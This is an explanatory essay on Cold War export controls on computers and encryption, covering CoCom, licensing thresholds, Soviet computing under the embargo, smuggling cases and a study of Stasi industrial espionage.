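# What Export Controls on Computers and Cryptography Achieved and What They Cost

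## What was controlled, when, and what would count as success

An export control bans the sale of an item or its know-how abroad, or requires a government licence for it. Between 1949 and the early 2000s, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of computers to rival states, chiefly the Soviet Union, its allies and China. For most of that period, the United States also applied the same export rules to encryption as to weapons. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

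The system grew out of wartime powers that Congress chose to extend. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, the Export Control Act of 1949 was meant to ease shortages of critical materials, support foreign policy, and protect national security. National security became the main purpose once the shortages passed. The NATO allies did not expect to match the Soviet bloc in troop numbers, and by the end of 1952 they had decided to put the quality of their forces ahead of the quantity. Relying on better technology gave them a reason to keep it from the Soviet bloc. The 1949 Act also left the executive branch largely free to decide what to control, with little public comment and almost no review by the courts, and later laws preserved that freedom.

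### Licences and dual-use goods

A licence is permission to make an export that the rules would otherwise forbid. *Export Controls* (1979), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, treats it as "an exception from control". In the 1980s almost every American export formally needed a licence. *Export Licensing of Computer Equipment* (1985), a law article, distinguishes general licences from validated licences. Exporters could mostly use general licences without asking anyone, as long as they followed the regulations. An agency had to approve validated licences in advance, so only these gave the government a chance to refuse.

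Whether an exporter has to apply depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now runs the system, notes in its *General Information* that a relatively small percentage of exports needs an application. Much of its work concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A computer that schedules trains can also do calculations for a weapons laboratory, and an official can't tell by inspecting it how it will be used.

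The controls cover more than shipments out of the United States. American goods generally stay under American rules after they leave the country, so a French firm that wanted to resell an American machine abroad could also need permission from the US government. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also legally counts as exporting it.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

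The United States could not keep goods from the Soviet Union if Britain or Japan was willing to sell them, so in November 1949 the allies agreed to form CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had 17 when its members voted to close it. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written founding agreement had existed. Members had an informal understanding that each would apply the decisions they had all agreed to through its own national law. CoCom could not punish a member that failed to do so. It worked in secret, in part because publicity might have forced some governments to leave.

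CoCom kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. The industrial list covered dual-use goods and caused most of the arguments. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 170 in August 1954 and stood at 149 in March 1976. These counts are at best a rough guide to how strict the controls were, because a single entry could cover every computer above a stated performance.

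A firm that wanted to sell something on the embargo list asked its government to seek an exception, and CoCom delegates met weekly in Paris to consider the requests. One objection was enough to block a sale, but CoCom refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests refused in 1977. Computers made up more than half the value of approved exceptions in every year from 1974 to 1977.

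The refusal counts understate how strict the embargo was. In 1976 applicants withdrew only 36 requests, but these were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved that year. Firms had little reason to submit requests they expected to be refused, and governments settled some awkward cases privately instead of bringing them to CoCom.

The United States always controlled more than CoCom did, particularly goods that it was almost alone in making. When other countries also made a controlled good, American exporters complained of foreign availability, meaning that foreign suppliers could provide comparable goods in enough quantity and quality to make the control ineffective.

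CoCom ended on 31 March 1994. Its former members kept using its lists as national rules until its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42, according to its *About Us* page. Members agree on common lists by consensus and report certain sales and refusals to one another, but each government alone decides whether to approve a sale, whereas a CoCom member could veto another member's export. The arrangement also names no target country. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, calls Wassenaar "far looser". Evidence from the years after 1994 is therefore largely about American rules, which the allies followed as far as they chose.

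### Machines and know-how

To control computer exports, officials choose a measure of performance, set a threshold, and require a licence for machines above it. In the 1970s and 1980s the measure was the processing data rate, in millions of bits per second. In August 1991 regulators switched to Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and all the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s used that unit. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The department explained in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that the old measure could no longer keep up with microprocessors. It rated machines made of ordinary chips too high relative to true supercomputers, and even experts had trouble agreeing on a machine's score.

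The replacement is simple enough to work through by hand:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds or multiplies 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight: 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in classic supercomputers that work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for everything else. A 2006 server processor that ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and delivered two results per cycle had an R of 0.0052. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives a score of 0.00156. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 such processors on Cray's own network scored about 1.6. If the same processors were installed in four-processor servers linked by ordinary Ethernet, the score would be only 0.00624, because the formula would count just one server. That is a 256-fold difference for identical chips, so the rule controls how computers are built as much as how fast they are.

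Officials did not always agree on what crossing a threshold meant. In 1985, according to the trade report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Defense Department officials described a processing data rate of 48 million as a "red line" above which the Soviet bloc could in effect buy no mainframes. Commerce officials replied that computers above that rate only received closer scrutiny.

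In 1974 the White House decided to raise the limit for routine computer sales to communist countries from 8 to 32 million bits per second. It wanted sellers to check on the more powerful machines every month. The decision, copied in the CIA file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), kept the restrictions on design methods, production equipment, specialised programs and programming services. Two years later a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that controls should focus more on design and manufacturing know-how and less on finished products. Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982) describes how Congress took up that view in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Inspectors can visit a machine, but know-how is harder to police because nobody can take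 back a process once an engineer has learned it.

Encryption is hard to classify because the same few pages of code are both a published method and a working tool. Officials graded it by key length, the number of bits in the key. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. The general limit for commercial exports was 40 bits in the early 1990s, and the government loosened it in several steps from 1996 on.

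The Commerce Department licensed computer exports throughout, but until the end of 1996 most encryption was on the United States Munitions List, which the State Department administers. This mattered to exporters because the munitions law did not require officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and courts could not review decisions to put items on the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences. A few kinds of encryption, such as smart cards and products for financial transactions, moved to Commerce in the early 1990s. The remaining non-military encryption moved on 30 December 1996 under the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), which stated that everything transferred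 remained controlled.

The Commerce Department normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but President Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) exempted encryption from that requirement. Clinton also ordered officials to treat encryption software as a product, on the ground that they controlled it for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed. A White House memorandum of the same day, *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), applied this to source code, the human-readable text of a program, because anyone can mechanically turn it into a running program. Posting such code on an internet site that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person posting it took precautions. Most of these restrictions ended on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption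 Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to non-government customers in all but a handful of embargoed countries, usually after a technical review.

| Date | Computers | Encryption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Export Control Act; the allies agree to form CoCom | CoCom's embargo treats encryption as a munition | Wallerstein and Snyder; Congressional Research Service |
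| 1954 | | The State Department's arms regulations begin | Wallerstein |
| 1974 | US limit for routine sales to communist states goes from 8 to 32 million bits per second | | CIA |
| 1979 | Export Administration Act shifts the emphasis to know-how | | Wallerstein |
| 1985 | Informal CoCom line at a processing data rate of 48 million | | *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* |
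| August 1991 | Mtops becomes the measure | | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| March 1994 | CoCom ends | CoCom ends | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| November 1996 | Wassenaar lists take effect | Wassenaar lists take effect | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| December 1996 | | Non-military encryption moves from State to Commerce | Department of State |
| January 2000 | | Any key length may go to most non-government customers | Bureau of Export Administration |
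| April 2006 | Adjusted Peak Performance replaces Mtops | | Bureau of Industry and Security |

### Three questions and a measure for each

Judging the controls means asking whether they slowed the rivals they were aimed at, what harm they did to others, and how soon their thresholds went out of date. Whether they succeeded also depends on what one thinks they were for. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom plainly failed if it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, since the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades. The verdict is much less clear if the aim was to preserve a Western lead in military technology.

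Measuring how many years a rival lagged is more useful than asking only whether the controls slowed it. The lag is the time between when the West first had a machine or process and when the rival had its equal. For encryption, the measure is how much later strong encryption came into ordinary use abroad than it would have without controls, because the NSA had an interest in foreign messages staying readable.

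Controls harm others through lost sales and through research that people give up or keep to themselves. Counting refused licences is a poor way to measure lost sales, because some customers will have bought a slower, permitted model from the same firm, while others will have avoided American suppliers from the start and so left no refusal on file. In July 1978 President Carter denied Sperry-Univac, an American manufacturer, a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the contract eventually went to a French firm. Sperry-Univac clearly lost a sale, and if the French machine did the job, the refusal caused little or no delay.

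The life of a threshold is the number of months from the day a rule takes effect until ordinary products on open sale exceed its limit. If ordinary machines double in speed every *d* months, and officials set the limit at *k* times the speed of an ordinary machine, the limit lasts *d* × log₂*k* months. For example, if the doubling time were 18 months, a limit at twice the ordinary speed would last a year and a half, and a limit at eight times the ordinary speed would last four and a half years. For encryption, the threshold's life ends when ordinary foreign software offers longer keys than American firms may export. An outdated threshold can still reduce exporters' sales, but it is unlikely to be slowing anyone.

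The lag is the hardest of these to interpret, because it has to be compared with the lag that would have occurred without controls, which nobody could observe. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. An effective embargo would produce a lead like that, but so would a Soviet economy that was bad at turning inventions into products, even if it could buy freely from the West. Philip Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The article *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which calls his study of Soviet acquisition of Western technology authoritative, gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it did obtain.

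To help tell the two explanations apart, one could ask whether Soviet industry lagged as badly in goods that nobody embargoed, whether the gap changed when the rules did, and what Soviet engineers managed to do with the Western machines they had. The answers would still not separate the causes cleanly, because the embargo covered specialised programs and programming services as well as hardware. A smuggled computer that sat half-used in a Soviet institute may be evidence of a clumsy economy, or of an embargo that failed to stop the machine but blocked the software and services needed to use it fully.

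## Soviet computing under the embargo: intelligence estimates, archives and smuggling cases

The Soviet Union began only a little behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, began operating in 1951, two years after the first British one, and in 1953 it became the third country to manufacture a computer in series. The gap opened over the next ten years. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributed this largely to different ideas of what computers were for. American firms found that offices would buy them to keep records, and those customers paid for better memories, printers and tape drives. Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientific and engineering calculation and thought they needed few of them. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series transistor computers between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories took about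 15 years to make perhaps 3,000 of their most important model, the M-20, and its transistor version, the M-220.

The embargo plays little role in this part of Goodman's account. The secrets of the transistor spread quickly through the West, and Goodman thought the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The military knew what the Americans were doing, so he inferred that it had chosen other priorities. The Soviet government also restricted its specialists' travel, which cut them off from the personal contacts through which engineers learn most.

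### The decision to copy IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet planners wanted computers for record-keeping in factories, railways and ministries. For that they needed a compatible family, a range of small to large machines that run the same programs, so that an office could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. IBM began producing such a family, the System/360, in 1964–65 and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970. The Soviet attempt of the same years, the Ural-10 series, had three models that were hard to program, and its makers probably built fewer than 1,000 machines.

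In 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers passed Resolution 1180/420, which made imports of foreign computers part of a plan to build up Soviet production quickly. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis on the export controls of the 1960s, treats the resolution as the moment when the Soviet Union tied its computing to Western designs. In December 1967 a deputy minister announced a new family of computers, the Unified System, soon better known as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series".

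Choosing IBM's design for Ryad took longer, according to Goodman. Some people in the Soviet bloc wanted their own design out of national pride, and Poland preferred to continue with machines based on British ones. The East Germans were already copying the System/360, probably with some access to IBM technology in Western Europe. They won the argument because a compatible machine could run IBM's huge stock of programs, and because imported IBM computers had worked well in Eastern Europe.

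In the months before the 1967 resolution, the United States had begun to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Cappiello argues that the prospect of buying such licences persuaded Soviet leaders to give up costly research of their own. If so, relaxing the controls helped to widen the gap with the West. But the argument rests mainly on the order of events, and Soviet engineers had started work in 1966–67 on two earlier machines that used the System/360's instruction set. The failure of the Ural machines and the success of IBM's would have been reason enough to copy the System/360. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry whom Cappiello quotes, said of the decision to copy that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

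### What the copies could do

The first Ryad machines went back to their Minsk factory for redesign within two months. Six models went on show in Moscow in May 1973, but only three were said to be in production. Leese (2023) notes in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* that planners called in 1970 for a 260 percent increase in computer output over five years, which the industry could not deliver. Ryad production in that period may have reached only a third of its target, though several thousand machines were running by 1979.

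The Ryad engineers kept IBM's instruction set and the connections between the main units, but built the circuits in their own way. They did not try to copy the hardware down to its components, which nobody had ever done with a large computer. Their machines could run programs on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars. Goodman saw no effective way to withhold those programs. Thousands of IBM customers around the world had them, and several bloc countries had legally bought small and medium System/360s, which came with software and the chance to join IBM's main user group. The American restrictions on specialised programs and programming services therefore did little to keep IBM's operating systems out of the bloc.

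Goodman's dates give a rough measure of the lag:

| Step | West | Soviet Union | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC (Britain), 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | about 6 years |
| Early use of integrated circuits | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 (first large-scale commercial use) | Nairi-3, a small machine, 1968–69 (first Soviet computer to use them) | at least 3 years |
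| Integrated circuits working well in a medium-sized computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 | 1972–73 | 7–8 years |
| Successful compatible family | IBM System/360, 1964–65 | Ryad, 1972–73 | about 8 years |

The two rows on integrated circuits differ because Soviet engineers built a first example fairly soon but took years to make the technology work in larger machines. The bloc did not catch up with its next family of computers either. IBM introduced the System/370 in 1970. By the end of 1978, the bloc's engineers had at least three prototypes of their version but had not yet begun serial production.

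The best Soviet machine for scientific computing was the BESM-6. Factories built more than 150 of them between 1965 and 1977. Its processor was about as fast as that of the CDC 3600, made by the American firm Control Data. But its main memory, built from magnetic cores, was slow and too small, and it lacked reliable disks, tapes and printers. Control Data's next machine, the CDC 6600, was available by 1964. US officials estimated in 1971 that the 6600 was up to 46 times as fast as the BESM-6, according to a study by the historian Mario Daniels, reprinted by the German academic exchange service, DAAD (2024).

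Storage and printing equipment lagged even when the processor was good enough. Most of Ryad's was at the level IBM had reached in the mid-1960s, and in 1973 customers could order only about half of the listed devices. Even so, Ryad gave ordinary Soviet users their first general supply of disk storage and Cyrillic printers. Bulgaria, which had started with the weakest industry of any participant, became the bloc's specialist in disk units.

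A shortage of memory also held back Soviet software. Since the mid-1950s, Western researchers had been developing programming languages that resemble English and ordinary mathematics. The programs that translate such languages into machine instructions took up most of the memory on a Soviet computer, so until the early 1970s Soviet programmers mostly wrote the instructions directly. Users also altered their machines to keep them running, so they often could not share programs even with owners of the same model. By 1979 Goodman considered software and customer service bigger problems than hardware.

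### Large computers under Western inspection

Because Soviet industry could not match the largest Western computers, Soviet agencies tried to buy them. In the late 1960s the physics institute at Serpukhov, which had the world's largest proton accelerator, wanted either an American CDC 6600 or two 1906-A computers from the British firm ICL. The US government refused a licence for the CDC 6600 in the summer of 1970 and vetoed the British sale in CoCom that November. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, persuaded President Nixon to reopen the case. Nixon approved the British sale in May 1971 on condition that Britain enforce safeguards against using the computers for nuclear weapons work.

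The Soviet government accepted these terms "without demur", although it did not admit foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986. NSDM 247, a White House decision of March 1974, made safeguards a general condition for selling large computers and some smaller ones. The safeguards varied from sale to sale. Buyers promised Western specialists free access to the computer room, and the seller's staff visited monthly or quarterly and reported to their own government. For the most powerful machines, the seller's engineers stayed on site for years. Some buyers also had to hand over records of everything the computer had calculated, which the US embassy passed to intelligence analysts. Officials could make the seller reduce a machine's power before delivery. They could also limit the stock of spare parts, so that the computer would eventually stop working if the buyer broke the agreement.

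The main cases show which computer sales officials would and would not approve. The figures are processing data rates in millions of bits per second. The BESM-6 had a rate of 13, and the 1974 limit for routine sales was 32.

| Buyer | Machine | Data rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serpukhov physics institute | ICL 1906-A | 44 | Vetoed in 1970, approved with safeguards in 1971 |
| Kama River truck plant | IBM 370/158 | 44 | Approved; IBM accepted the safeguards in March 1975 |
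| Intourist, the state travel agency | Two IBM 370/158s | 88 | Refused in September 1975 |
| Intourist | IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Approved with safeguards in September 1976 |
| Hydrometeorological Center, Moscow | CDC Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Refused in mid-1977 |

Sellers had to pay for the inspections. ICL spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year on them at Serpukhov. The German delegate to CoCom calculated that five years of monthly visits to a computer worth 4 million marks would cost about 5 per cent of its price. The British delegate said that ten years of quarterly visits could cost more than the profit on a sale. American officials thought their allies were exaggerating and replied that safeguards were "not a cost issue but a security issue".

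The terms of the safeguards are much better documented than their results. The inspectors worked for the companies that had sold the machines, and a report of misuse would have endangered their employers' next sale. IBM disliked asking its staff "to engage in surveillance". Records of a computer's work could reveal a suspicious calculation, but analysts still had to recognise it, and critics worried about military calculations that might last only a tenth of a second. The government also made exceptions to the rules. Papers in the CIA file show that in October 1976 it approved a Control Data computer for China, while acknowledging that the terms did not meet the safeguards in NSDM 247. The Secretary of State wanted the sale for foreign policy reasons, and the Secretary of Defense judged that it would add little to China's military strength.

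A computer could help the Soviet army even if it was used only as its licence allowed, because safeguards covered the computer and not the goods it helped produce. The Kama plant, which had a licensed IBM computer and other Western equipment, made trucks, and some of them carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan in 1979.

The Moscow weather centre's request for a Cyber 76 is the clearest case of the embargo withholding something the Soviet Union could not make for itself. The centre was one of three that processed data for the United Nations' worldwide weather network, and it had a single BESM-6. American meteorologists said its forecasts were poorer than their own mainly because it lacked a large enough computer. The Cyber 76 would have brought it to about the level of the network's regional centre in Montréal. But the machine was more than sixteen times as powerful as the one at Kama, and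 the US government refused the sale after almost two years of review. Control Data had a commercial interest in such decisions, and its chief executive, Norris, wrote to complain about the Pentagon's "inconsistent" reviews, according to the online journal Phenomenal World (2021).

By then the Bucy Report of 1976 had changed the argument inside the US government. It argued that Soviet engineers would probably learn little by taking a machine apart. According to Leese, the greater fear was that years of running and maintaining advanced computers would teach Soviet staff how to design and make them. The report extended this worry to ordinary commercial computers, because their widespread use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. That argument had no obvious limit, since almost any use of a computer teaches somebody something. Ryad gives it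 some support, because the engineers who adapted IBM's operating systems became more capable, but Goodman noted that they took as long over the work as IBM had taken to do it the first time.

### What the KGB collected

Soviet agencies also acquired Western technology without export licences. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire this technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing so worldwide, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. About sixty worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred from the embassy in Tokyo. They placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a larger figure from CIA director William Casey, "several thousand Soviet-bloc collection officers", but this included officers from the Soviet Union's allies.

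Much of what Western governments learned about this effort came from papers that a former engineer in Directorate T provided under the code name Farewell. In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure included technology the services collected openly as well as what they stole, and it doesn't measure what Soviet industry did with the technology.

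Soviet archives show a good deal of waste. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe ministries, factories and intelligence departments outbidding one another for the same goods. A truck plant, military factories, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be after the same IBM computer, and ministries often asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. The embargo caused some of this duplication, since a buyer who could order freely from IBM would not need several intelligence agencies to look for one computer. But the lack of coordination was a Soviet problem. Goodman described an economy unofficially divided into fiefdoms, whose managers had little say over their suppliers and customers.

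### Two diversions from route to result

In November 1983 American and European officials seized a VAX 11/782, a powerful computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, on its way to the Soviet Union (Burks, *Moscow-Bound Computer Is Seized*, *New York Times*, 21 November 1983). The equipment had first gone to South Africa, apparently as a normal delivery from the manufacturer, and then to Europe. On 23 November *Computer probe* (1983), in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, reported that Swedish police and customs officers had been watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg since the weekend. South Africa and the United States each opened an investigation.

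The seized equipment later went to the US Air Force, which gave the Defense Department an old IBM 4341 in exchange. The department used the IBM to track export licences and put up a notice, quoted by Tech Monitor, dedicating the new computer centre "to the KGB, which funded this project". Galeev and Sastry nevertheless list the VAX affair among diversions that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. The seized machines cannot have done so, although other shipments in the same scheme might have. Demand for VAX computers continued after the seizure. In December 1988, US customs officers arrested a man in Miami over an attempt to send a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

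In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union, and the Norwegian state arms company Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that made propellers for submarines. Such machines can cut curved propeller blades very precisely, and more accurate blades make less noise. The sellers shipped the goods directly. The Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as an older model that CoCom did not control. The suppliers then adjusted the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984.

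American analysts noticed unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* says the sale came to light in 1982, but the suppliers were still working on the machines then, so the later date is more plausible. Both works, like Galeev and Sastry, credit the machines with making the submarines quieter, but none of the three compares noise measurements from before and after the machines arrived. The Soviet navy may already have begun to quieten its submarines by other means, and quieter engines or pumps could also explain the improvement.

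French firms were already selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, and Toshiba, which had refused earlier Soviet requests, changed its mind when it learned of those sales. If the French machines could do some of the same work, Toshiba's added less than the scandal suggested. The sale was worth $17 million, but Americans put the damage at $30 billion. Merton traces the $30 billion figure mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

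### Why known cases give no success rate

Officials could not calculate how often smuggling succeeded, because they knew neither how many shipments smugglers attempted nor how many arrived. The American enforcement office of the mid-1970s was small. Commerce Department figures in the CIA file show that three people reviewed 2,324 intelligence reports in the 1975 financial year. The figures also include 51 full investigations, 18 of which involved computers or related equipment. More than half began with information from the trade, presumably often from competitors or suspicious suppliers. Commerce officials admitted that they had no systematic way to uncover deliberate diversions themselves.

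If officials learn of each diversion with probability *d*, *K* known cases imply a total of about *K*/*d*. Fifty-one known cases would then mean about 100 diversions if *d* were one half, and about 1,000 if it were one in twenty. The file gives no value for *d*.

Discovery could also depend on the buyer's mistakes. In 1982 federal agents in California seized a $70,000 system for analysing aircraft and satellite photographs that had been illegally exported to the Soviet Union through Britain. The Soviet owners had sent it back to the manufacturer for repairs and an upgrade, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US*. If they had been able to repair it themselves, the case might never have been discovered.

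A growing number of seizures could mean more smuggling or better policing. The 46 investigations that involved strategic goods bound for communist countries covered goods worth $9.5 million, but monetary value is a poor measure of importance, because one machine that makes thousands of chips can matter more than several finished computers.

### How far behind, according to whom

The Soviet Union had far fewer computers than the United States. The CIA estimated that it made 800 in 1970, while American firms made 16,000. About 63,000 computers were in use in the United States at the time and perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 in the Soviet Union, though Goodman thought one of the published counts behind the Soviet figure was much too low. In 1971 the CIA judged Soviet machines to be "at least a generation behind" in quality.

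Estimates in years differ widely, and most came from people with a stake in the answer. Mountain's 1978 estimate of two to five years for electronics came from inside the Defense Department's export control effort, whose staff had reason to show that it helped. Several years later, the department used the Farewell papers to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department was then arguing for stricter enforcement, and a shrinking lead supported its case.

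These two figures from the same department are hard to reconcile. If the lead in microelectronics was still close to ten years in 1978, Mountain was either measuring something else or his figure was far too low. For the lead to shrink by six years in a decade, as the later estimate implies, Soviet industry would have had to cover sixteen years of Western progress in ten. Soviet laboratories may have progressed that fast with their best chips, but Goodman's dates for complete computers show no such acceleration up to 1979.

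In 1986 the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, roughly twice the gap in the Pentagon's estimate for about the same time. It agreed that imported Western technology had narrowed the gap, but thought export controls were only "possibly" one cause of it and gave more weight to poor Soviet production and management. James Noren, a former CIA economist quoted by Merton, said the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the controls. The CIA did not run them and had less reason than the Pentagon to defend them, but its directors had an interest in stressing the threat from Soviet spies, as Casey's and McMahon's public statements show.

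### Embargo, absorption or imitation

American licence rules did not keep engineers or spare parts from Soviet-made computers, so these machines offer a test of the rival explanation, that the Soviet economy could not absorb the technology it acquired. Goodman quotes a Soviet press report on a research institute in Uzbekistan that had run one of these computers, a Ryad, for three years in a room without air conditioning. It kept overheating and worked three hours a day against a norm of fifteen. Another, at the institute's Bukhara branch, had stood idle since 1974. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union, because planners rewarded factories for the number of processors they made and hardly at all for keeping customers' machines running.

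Legal imports often fared no better. Hanson found that Western equipment left the Soviet chemical industry dependent on more Western equipment. At one plant, Soviet managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Political control of information may explain part of that, since copiers could also be used to reproduce unauthorized texts, but such control was a domestic obstacle and not a result of the embargo.

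This evidence is weakest for the military, where the embargo mattered most. Goodman admitted knowing very little about how well the military used its computers, and noted that the military, the KGB and the party did not usually accept poor service. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also describes the Soviet military as reasonably good at innovation, with first claim on money, equipment and talent. A neglected computer in Bukhara is therefore weak evidence of how a missile design bureau used its machines. The Pentagon's estimate that acquisitions halved the American lead also implies that Soviet engineers could use what they acquired. If that estimate is right, access to Western technology made a difference, and denying it could too.

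Sulim blamed the decision to copy. The historian Chris Miller argues that copying ensured the Soviet Union would stay behind, because the West had moved on by the time a copy was ready. The intervals between IBM's computer families and their Ryad versions fit this argument. Yet the American company RCA had copied the System/360's architecture before the Soviet bloc did, and Japanese firms copied it with the most success. They had suppliers who could deliver good components and customers who could buy from competitors. Copying also did not replace all Soviet design work. Leese writes that the Soviet Union discontinued most of its independent computer development, but according to Goodman, Ryad used only a fraction of the country's known production capacity, and much of the rest went to secret military and scientific machines.

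The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) sets out a modest standard for the embargo, which many supporters of the controls shared. Because a determined state could eventually get any item it wanted, controls worked if they caused delay or made the item harder and more expensive to obtain. By that standard they had some success. The Soviet Union paid for a worldwide collection effort, accepted foreign inspectors in its computer rooms and went without the Cyber 76. It also lobbied hard against the controls, which Merton considers perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. But the lobbying shows only that Soviet leaders wanted the goods, and they also wanted many of the machines that their institutes later left idle.

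Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" did seriously constrain Soviet military development. That conclusion is easiest to defend for the largest scientific computers, because the Soviet Union had no equivalent, few Western firms made them, and machines of that size were hard to hide. For ordinary computing, the Soviet system explains more of the lag than the embargo does. The bloc had IBM's software and thousands of its own IBM-compatible machines, but could not keep many of them in use.

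Even the Soviet military had shortages that are hard to attribute to the embargo. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Defence Ministry did not have computers in every office. He said that the Soviet Union could not make computers widely available "for reasons you know well", and that it would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. Gelb published the conversation from memory in 1992, and Leese quotes it.

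## Statistical studies of how denied countries and firms responded

The Soviet evidence can't separate the effects of the embargo from those of the Soviet economy, because the whole country was subject to both. Economists have tried to isolate the effects of lost access to foreign technology by comparing industries or firms that lost more of it with those that lost less. Their studies also test the old claim that denying a country technology pushes it to invent its own. In 1996 a National Academies report on encryption warned that export controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition", and critics of today's controls on China make a similar argument.

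### The return to East German spying

East Germany was under the CoCom embargo, and its secret police, the Stasi, had informants in the West who collected industrial secrets. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used the Stasi's records to estimate what this information was worth to East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

The Stasi's database described each piece of information with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the 2,000 most common keywords, where they could, to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. A report with the keywords "electrochemistry", "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted towards both chemicals and electronics. The analysis leaves out almost a fifth of the reports because they had no keyword linked to a sector. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the study covered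 151,627 pieces of information.

Glitz and Meyersson then asked whether sectors that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They measured this by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in the gap over the next three years = β × (reports ÷ output) + effect of the starting gap + effect of the difference in patenting + sector effect + year effect

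The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and the reports are those received in the previous three years. The sector effect removes permanent differences between industries, and the year effect removes anything that affected all industries at once. The equation therefore compares each sector with itself at times when it received more or fewer reports. Glitz and Meyersson estimated β at −0.052, which means that one extra report per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5 percent over the next three years.

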